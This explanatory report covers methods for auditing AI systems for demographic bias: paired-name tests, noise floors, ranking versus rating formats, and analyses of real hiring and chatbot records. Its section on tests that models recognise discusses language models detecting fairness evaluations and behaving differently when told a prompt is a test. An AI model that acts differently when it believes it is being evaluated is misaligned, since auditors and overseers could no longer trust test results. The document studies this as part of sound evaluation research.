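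It can also be unclear which treatment is better. In 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description, and collected more than 1.7 million responses. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

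For medical systems, an auditor needs a clinician to say what each case requires before comparing the groups, because more care is not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a patient with chest pain who gets a psychiatric referral may lose time that a scan would have saved. An auditor who assumed that more care is always better would conclude that the models favoured Black and LGBTQIA+ patients.

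### Customer-service calls

Call centres have begun to use language models to grade their workers. Human reviewers usually check fewer than 5% of calls, while a model can grade every transcript. It answers questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and writes advice on how to improve. The grades can affect pay and promotion, so the workers are the ones at risk of discrimination here. Conversation logs offer better evidence of how AI assistants treat customers.

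Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They edited the transcripts in 13 ways that should not affect the worker's grade. Some edits changed the worker's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others added background information, such as a job title or earlier grades, or changed the worker's manner, such as by making the wording more formal. Another model checked that each edited transcript kept its original meaning.

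Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed, depending on the model. These averages are not rates of discrimination, because they cover both protected characteristics and things like formality. Information about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. If earlier reviewers marked some workers down because of their ethnicity, a model that relies on those grades will perpetuate the unfairness, even though a past grade is not itself a protected characteristic.

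To test for bias by ethnicity and religion, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed only the worker's name in one version, and in another also added cues such as a few words of Spanish or the expression "Inshallah" to the worker's speech. These language cues were a persistent source of bias. Explicitly instructing the models to be fair helped modestly. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but the most accurate models were not necessarily the fairest.

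A question such as whether the worker greeted the customer usually has a right answer, unlike most hiring decisions. If the verdict changes with the worker's name, at least one verdict is wrong, and a reviewer can read the transcript to find out which.

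## When the test itself produces the result

A paired test treats a changed answer as a sign that the name mattered, but the model might have changed its answer even if the name had stayed the same, or favoured whichever applicant it read first. A test can also miss real bias, for example when its cases are so clear-cut that no name could change the decision. Researchers have made both kinds of mistake, and several found one in their own work.

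### Noise between runs

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a medical agent's decisions change when its input is identical. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, which is its noise floor. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

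*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that even at a temperature of zero, models grading other models' answers changed their verdicts between runs, on 0.13% of items for Claude Haiku and 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor therefore has to measure how much results vary between identical runs on the actual system, with the settings it will use.

Suppose decisions flip in 9% of pairs when the name changes and in 8.7% when nothing changes. It is tempting to conclude that the name has no effect, but a flip rate barely responds to bias. If p and q are the chances of a "yes" under the two names, then on average:

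flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

An assistant might approve a borderline loan application 50% of the time under name A and 60% of the time under name B. Two runs under name A disagree 50% of the time and two runs under name B disagree 48% of the time, so the floor, the average disagreement from randomness alone, is 49%. Comparing one run under each name gives a flip rate of 50%, so a ten-point advantage in approval raises the flip rate by only one point.

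The direction of the flips is far more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, the assistant would approve only name B about 300 times and only name A about 200 times, and McNemar's test would easily detect that difference. The test misses effects that cancel out across applicants. To find those, an auditor has to run each case many times under both names.

### Comparing six groups with two runs

AgentFairBench scores each profile under six names, and Morla and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they compared that spread with the difference between two runs of an unchanged profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, but nearly all of the substantial disparity they inferred from this was an artefact of the comparison.

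The highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are. Two dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected range of six runs is 2.534σ, about 2.25 times the expected difference between two runs, 1.128σ.

Suppose a résumé screener's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the applicant's name has no effect on them. Two runs of the same file will differ by 4.5 points on average. If the auditor scores the file once under each of six names, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 10.1 points on average. The spread across names will then look more than twice as large as the noise, even though noise accounts for all of it.

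| Number of groups | Expected range, in standard deviations | Ratio to the difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.534 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a "yes", two runs will disagree 18% of the time, and six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

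An auditor can correct this by running the unchanged file six times and using the range of those scores as the noise floor, so that the comparison is between two sets of six scores. Morla and colleagues saved money by simulating six-run ranges from two or three repeats of each case. Correcting the comparison reduced the number of combinations of model, task and instruction with spreads above the noise floor from 32 of 40 to ten. In those ten, the model varied so little between runs that the ratio of spread to noise floor was unreliable.

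### Shuffling the names

A small penalty that always falls on the same group can hide inside an ordinary-looking spread. A randomisation test can find it:

1. Average each group's scores across all profiles, and record the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.
2. Within each profile, shuffle the six group labels at random among the six scores, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
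4. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If names make no difference, the real labels are one more random arrangement. A gap under the real labels that only 1% of shuffles match is therefore good evidence that names matter.

The test has to use group averages. Shuffling labels within a profile doesn't change that profile's highest or lowest score, so a test based on the gap between them would give the same result for every shuffle and could never detect bias.

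The two methods flagged different combinations in AgentFairBench. The four hiring results in which white men's names scored lowest passed the randomisation test, although their spreads were no wider than noise. Two results from Llama 3.1 8B had wide spreads, but no group consistently scored higher or lower than the others. An auditor who used only the spread would have reported the two Llama results and missed the other four.

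### Changing the question

Even with noise under control, the form of the question can affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether this explains why hiring studies disagree about the direction of bias. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real fundraising campaigns, and attached names associated with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women.

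When 14 models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian applicants higher by smaller margins. When the same models ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 places lower than white ones. Hispanic applicants may also have ranked slightly lower, while Black applicants ranked neither higher nor lower. An auditor could therefore find bias for or against Asian applicants in the same models, depending on whether the test used ratings or rankings.

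The models also divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each applicant a different story, balanced so that no group's stories were more sympathetic overall. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

Some of that increase is probably noise. The $121 is the average size of the models' gaps, regardless of direction, and chance inflates such an average once the amounts vary from story to story. The reason for the need also mattered much more than the name. Applicants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

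### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that the law regulates more closely. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from AgentFairBench and attached the 40 names Lukk used. They sent 40,726 requests in total to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time, with ties allowed. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

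The researchers planned 36 comparisons, setting Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half of Lukk's figure, and shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. The gap in disguised hiring rankings was 0.03 places, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers again found no significant gap when the models returned decisions through a software call, as an agent would, but that test was smaller and could have missed a gap of up to four points.

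The ratings may still contain a small real advantage. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074), which would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's appeals through their five models. The ratings and rankings differed in the directions Lukk had found, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something about charitable appeals. It may also depend on forced rankings, since a model that cannot give ties has to put equal applicants in some order.

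### How much a null result rules out

A study can find no bias because there is none or because its method cannot detect any. One way to check is to alter the data to disadvantage one group by a known amount and see whether the analysis detects the disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
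| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis recovered the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty was only 0.067 places, so testing with planted disparities was not enough on its own to determine whether the penalty was present.

An equivalence test addresses this more directly. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference worth ruling out, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published gaps as their margins. For hiring ratings, the interval reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090.

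For hiring rankings, the original 150 sets of applications could not rule out a gap of up to 0.174 places, well above the margin of 0.067. The researchers added 600 sets, which lowered that limit to 0.052. A gap of 0.067 places is equivalent to one group dropping one place in every 15 rankings, so the test rules out quite a small effect. The researchers disclosed that they decided to add the extra sets after seeing the first result. They fixed the margin before analysing the new data.

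They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The smallest gaps those tests could reliably detect were 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. The ranking result is conclusive for hiring but not for lending or triage. The ratings rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three domains.

Test cases can also prevent bias from appearing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews first gave four models cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied the rating every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied number cannot reveal bias, so the researchers removed the ratings and started again.

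In their larger study, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of the 1,386 comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, estimated pain differed between groups by no more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often. When Young and Matthews corrected for the comparisons within each configuration separately, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients.

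### Order and mismatched applications

In the disguised rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed applicant gained 0.11 places. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The estimates are too imprecise to show that order mattered more than race or sex, but it mattered about as much.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models choose items near the start of a list more often as the list gets longer, even when the correct answers are evenly spread. Labels can also skew choices. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), one résumé-ranking model seemed to favour the first résumé largely because it was always labelled "A".

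If a system favors the applicant listed first, and an auditor always lists the white applicant first, the result will look like racial bias. Putting each group in each position equally often removes this distortion from the audit, but the deployed system will still favor applicants at the top of a list for no good reason. If the list is alphabetical, the same people benefit every time.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found an apparent racial penalty that their own test had created. When they reworded the rating instructions and repeated part of the hiring test, Black applicants seemed to lose about 0.3 points relative to white ones. The schedule for this smaller test happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96, and the ones with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the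 new wording shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 points. An auditor who analyses only part of a paired test should check that every group still has the same applications.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may detect that it is taking a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the request contained a set of four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups, the models, answering in their own words, described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They had also given all four applicants the same rank in every such set.

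The control sets do not support the conclusion that the models recognised the test and hid a racial preference. In those sets, all the names came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models again called the request a fairness test 89% of the time and again tied the applicants in every set. Equal ranks are the right answer for equally qualified applicants, so the ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank real people, whose applications always differ.

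Measures of recognition also depend on how the researcher asks. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they labelled 70% of the disguised racial comparisons as fairness tests, but also 74% of the disguised sets with no racial comparison. When they described the purpose in their own words, those figures were only 2% and 5%, respectively. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that measures recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

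There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias in almost all of them, though the bias was unrelated to race or sex. Telling a model about a test is a stronger intervention than letting it notice one, so this result does not show how much recognition affects an ordinary hiring audit.

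Lukk offers three explanations for the equal payments in the obvious tests. The models may have recognised an audit, learned a response to prompts that resemble bias tests, or treated equal needs equally. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. An employer whose screener assesses files one at a time can avoid much of this difficulty by submitting each file separately. When models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study were given a single application, none described it in its own words as a fairness test.

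### What a name signals

Even a perfectly balanced test measures responses to names, and names suggest more than race and sex. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they associated with the 30 names in AgentFairBench. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never white names. They associated Hispanic names with being born abroad in 95% of ratings, and found Black names less familiar than the others.

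A lower score for Black names could be a response to race, class or unfamiliarity. Black applicants lose out in each case, but the cause affects who else is at risk. A model that responds to class would also mark down white applicants whose names suggest poverty. An auditor can test this by adding white names associated with lower status and Black names associated with higher status.

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had to choose between names tended to pick those that were more popular or associated with women, older people or white people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that an association with status does not by itself show that a model makes biased decisions. A model may link a surname with elite universities and still ignore it when scoring a résumé.

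Individual names can also distort a result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher on average than that of a white man called Greg Baker. The difference from another white man, Todd Walsh, was only 0.010 points. An auditor who had used only the name Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against white men.

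### Reconciling the results

These null results seem to conflict with the hiring gaps that Gao and colleagues found and the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the studies signalled race differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals within the same three models, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Each request signalled the user's race or sex through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, or race alone through dialect.

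Signalling race through names or earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit statements of race often produced a difference, but its direction could depend on the signal. For example, when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six signals on seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* and also found that the choice of signal can change a study's conclusion about bias. A null result for names therefore does not rule out discrimination against people who write in African American English.

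Context is another likely reason. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, while Karvonen and Marks found that racial gaps sometimes appear only after an employer adds realistic details. The choice of signal and the amount of context are the best-supported explanations so far, because researchers have made gaps appear or disappear within a single model by changing either one.

The choice of test cases may also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles, and the near-zero difference in shortlisting suggests that few were borderline enough for a name to change the decision. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements and candidates, but they also tested different models.

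An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same current models the same real applications and changing one feature at a time. It could replace names with dialect, add an employer's full prompt, include more borderline applicants, or forbid ties. Planting a disparity at each step would show whether the test could still detect bias. If a gap appeared only after the employer's details were added, context would explain it. If no gap appeared at any step but older models still showed one on the same applications, the change in models would be the more likely explanation.

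## Records of real decisions

If a company has kept every score its résumé screener gave last year, along with each applicant's race and sex, an auditor can count how often each group passed. The counts reflect everything that affected real applicants, including their dialect, their colleges, the employer's full prompt and the order in which the software listed them. The auditor doesn't have to choose the applicants, the signal of race or sex, or the wording of the prompt, as a researcher running a paired test does. Each of those choices can change the result.

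A paired test and an analysis of decision records can give different results for the same system without either being wrong. If a screener marks down employment gaps, a paired test that changes only the name will show no difference, but the records may show women passing less often than men. If another screener marks down Black names, but the Black applicants for one job happen to be better qualified than the white ones, the selection rates may be equal, and only a paired test will reveal the penalty.

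An employer can also run an experiment before launch, when the system hasn't yet affected any real applicants, and can test how it treats a group that rarely applies. But only records can show how many people the system turned away, and for which jobs.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Companies rarely let outsiders see records of real decisions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records from pymetrics, under an agreement that let the vendor remove confidential information but not block publication. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

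Classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, scored these applications based on how applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 employees already in the role from random people in its database. The classifier then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Because these classifiers were not language models, the size of any gap in these data is a poor guide to how a language model would behave, but an auditor can analyse any screener's pass-or-fail decisions in the same way.

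### A test with two conditions

Bommasani and colleagues took their test from the EEOC's guidance. A position fails if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also too large to put down to chance. To check for chance, they calculated a z-statistic:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the group's selection rate, s₂ is the rate of the most selected group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same true rate, so a z of 4 means the actual gap is four times that size. The test requires a z of at least 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

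The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), uses a warehouse job and a finance job to explain why the test has to look at each position separately. With invented numbers, the example works like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.88, for white applicants | 2.3 |
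| Finance job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67, for Black applicants | 4.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 0.92, for Black applicants | 1.5 |

For the finance job, p is 200/400 = 0.5, so the typical chance gap is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05. The actual gap is 0.20, which gives a z of 4, and the job fails both conditions. The warehouse job passes because its ratio is above 0.8, although its gap is statistically significant. The pooled figures pass easily, but a Black applicant turned down for the finance job gains nothing from the higher pass rate at the warehouse.

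Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose 60% of applicants from every group are accepted for the warehouse job and 20% for the finance job. If 300 Black people apply for the finance job and 100 for the warehouse job, while 300 white people apply for the warehouse job and 100 for the finance job, the pooled acceptance rates are 30% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.6.

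### Results for each position

Pymetrics had earlier pooled its applications and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled theirs, with an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but the results changed when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions that failed for this group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
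|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

A gap reaches statistical significance more easily when a position has more applicants, which may partly explain why the 10.6% of positions that failed the test received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. The 25.9% is a share of applications, though Stanford HAI describes it as a share of applicants. Of Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position that failed the test for their group. If the models for the failing positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

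Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the disparity. Of the broad occupational groups examined, only architecture and engineering had an impact ratio below 0.8 for any racial group, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling data from many employers rests on a misreading of the EEOC's guidance, which concerns how an individual employer treats applicants for a particular job. They add that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let a vendor pool data this way. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

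### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Before any correction for the number of tests, 136 positions (17.6%) failed for Black applicants. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, reduced this to 82. It is designed to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the results it flags.

The method uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same true selection rate. Suppose an auditor tests five positions and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30.

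1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own limit, which is 0.05 multiplied by its place in the list and divided by the number of tests. The limits here are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Here it is 0.028, because 0.045 is above 0.04 and 0.30 is above 0.05.
4. Flag that position and every position before it, which makes three.

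Without a correction, the auditor would flag four positions. The Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.01 limit to all five and flag only one.

A company checking its own vacancy has no reason to correct for the hundreds of positions at pymetrics' other clients. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to law enforcement, since the EEOC could choose to investigate the employers whose positions failed.

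The correction leaves another source of false alarms in place. At each position, the test compares a group with whichever group did best, and the best of several groups tends to look better than it really is. With four equally large groups and no real differences, a given group's z would pass 1.96 about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the auditor had chosen the comparison group in advance. This effect cannot explain a failure rate of 17.6%, especially as a position fails only if the ratio is also below 0.8.

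The problem grows when an auditor divides applicants into more groups. Bommasani and colleagues report that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed the test for Black women. They compared Black women with whichever combination of race and sex was selected most often, so part of the increase from 25.9% may come from having more groups to compare.

### Missing race data

Race was missing for 59.8% of the applicants. People reported their own race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask them. The researchers did not try to guess the missing answers, and they had no names to guess from. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded hundreds of the 1,746 positions.

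Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result. They could not count affected applicants whose race they did not know, and some positions with real disparities had too little data to test. Missing answers can also hide a disparity at a position that stays in the analysis. Suppose the model recommends 45% of 200 Black applicants and 60% of 200 white applicants for a job. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 3.0, so the position fails. If only 40% of each group report their race, and the model recommends them at the same rates as the full group, the ratio is still 0.75 but z drops to 1.9, so the position passes.

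The effect on the rates themselves is harder to predict, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't. In the same example, the model recommends 90 of the 200 Black applicants. If 45 of those 90 report their race but only 40 of the other 110 do, the records will show a selection rate of 45/85, or 53%, instead of 45%. The impact ratio will appear to be 0.88, which hides a real disparity. Different reporting habits could instead make the disparity look larger than it is.

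### Rejection by every employer

Pymetrics' records can show whether people rejected by one employer also fail elsewhere, because each applicant had a single ID across all the vendor's clients. An employer's own records cover only its own decisions. Pymetrics also stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application in the next 330 days. Different companies shared 42 of the models, and someone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score from both. Few people did this, and most who applied more than once were scored by different models, though these relied largely on the same games.

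Among people who made four applications, 10% received no recommendation at all. The figure was 4% among those who made ten, though only 522 people did so, which makes the 4% about 21 people. To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers compared them with what independent decisions would produce:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates at the k positions. Pymetrics' models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. At that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four if the decisions were independent. This is a rough estimate because rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the rates for the positions each person applied to. For every number of applications they examined, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions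 were independent.

The shared games are one possible reason. Another is that some people are weaker candidates for all these jobs, so employers using separate methods would also tend to reject them. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of an independent measure of applicants' quality limits the finding.

For comparison, the researchers went back to Kline and colleagues' field experiment and treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as one applicant. Every employer rejected these applicants about as often as would be expected if employers made their decisions independently. After four applications, 28.9% had been rejected everywhere, compared with a predicted 33.3%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, so their data contained no consistently weak applicants. Employers with identical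 tastes could have produced nearly the same result, so the contrast with pymetrics cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between people.

The researchers also checked whether the rejected applicants had simply chosen the wrong jobs. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so the company could run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. Under that limit, it took 25 applications per person before fewer than 0.1% were rejected everywhere. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. An auditor could run the same test with a language model and stored résumés, but would have to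 run each résumé several times because the scores can vary.

A person can be rejected everywhere for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic. But discrimination does more damage when companies share a model, because a model that disadvantages Black applicants at one company will probably disadvantage them at the others.

### What a gap leaves unexplained

A failed test does not show why the selection rates differ. The groups may have differed in the traits the games were meant to measure, or the games may have measured something irrelevant. Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model, and an earlier study funded by the company found that all seven models inspected were trained with a constraint against adverse impact. A model may still pass on the vendor's test data and fail with the people who apply for a particular job, which an audit before launch cannot detect.

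The records also do not show whether the gaps were justified. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine how well the scores predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also did not know whom the employers hired. Their results therefore do not prove that any employer broke the law.

When people and software share a decision, it can be hard to tell which step produced a gap. Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, uses a platform called TalentClue to search for candidates, and its analysts then draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted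 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. There was no comparable gap in low-paid or part-time work.

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of who used those filters, which search terms they entered or which profiles the search left out. It also had no data on candidates' skills or experience. The auditors therefore could not tell how much of the gap came from the platform, the analysts or the candidates. Gender was missing from 24% of the records. People aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear at all, so an auditor could not calculate a selection rate for them.

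The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving every rate would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement may only reflect tougher competition for places.

### Later outcomes and AI interviews

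Records are more informative when they include applicants' later outcomes. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real technology jobs in the United States. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews, so differences between applicants cannot explain why their scores diverged. Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women than those based on the recruiters' scores, and over 7 points more people from under-represented racial groups, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants. The AI scores were also generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later.

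That is some evidence that the AI scores measured something useful. The pymetrics data could not provide such evidence. But having a job a year later does not show that someone would perform well in the advertised one. If other employers discriminate, a tool can predict who gets hired partly by reproducing their preferences.

Avery and colleagues also found that many applicants left before anyone could score them. Asking people to record their answers on their own reduced the share who continued by about 53%, compared with requiring no interview, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. An auditor who calculated selection rates only from completed interviews would miss the women who left.

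There is little evidence of this kind on language-model systems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI recruitment, and none evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. The largest recent field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those hired were no less productive.

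This increase is an average for all applicants, so it could hide a large gain for men and a small one for women, or the reverse. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that people interviewed by the AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by a human. That is encouraging, but applicants rarely know how an interviewer treated anyone else, so their impressions cannot replace a comparison of offers. An auditor with the full records could compare the gap in offer rates between men and women after AI interviews with the same gap after human interviews. Because the researchers assigned the interviewers at random, any difference between the two gaps beyond chance would be an effect of using the AI.

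## Conversation logs and users' judgments

People who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT see only the answers to their own questions, much like the applicants in that experiment. An auditor usually can't calculate a selection rate. If a man and a woman both ask for help with a cover letter, both get one, and any unfairness is in the wording, such as a more modest tone in hers. But the developer has a record of what people ask and can test how an answer would change if someone else had asked.

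Researchers call fairness to an AI system's users first-person fairness. Hiring and lending tests concern third-person fairness, where an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people.

### Rerunning requests under other names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, developed the standard method at OpenAI. ChatGPT often learns a user's name, for example from a draft email or from its memory of earlier conversations. The name can therefore serve as the signal in a paired test:

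1. Take a request from a real conversation.
2. Generate one answer for a user called John and another for a user called Amanda, keeping the request the same.
3. Show both answers to a second model, the grader, without saying which name produced which, and ask whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. Have people judge some of the same pairs, to check the grader.
5. Calculate how often harmful differences appear in each kind of task.

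A flip rate would be useless here because two open-ended answers almost always differ in some way. In one of OpenAI's examples, the reply to "hi" included "How's it going?" when the user's name was Jack and "How is your day going?" when it was Jill. The grader has to separate harmless variation like this from stereotyping.

The method works best for a single answer, because in a longer conversation the user's second message responds to the first answer and may make no sense after a different one. To test a whole conversation, the auditor would need a person or another model to play the user.

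OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarises results for six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Neither the quality of the answers nor the rate of factual errors depended on the user's name, so a check for false statements would have found no difference. The grader, GPT-4o, judged that answers reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate.

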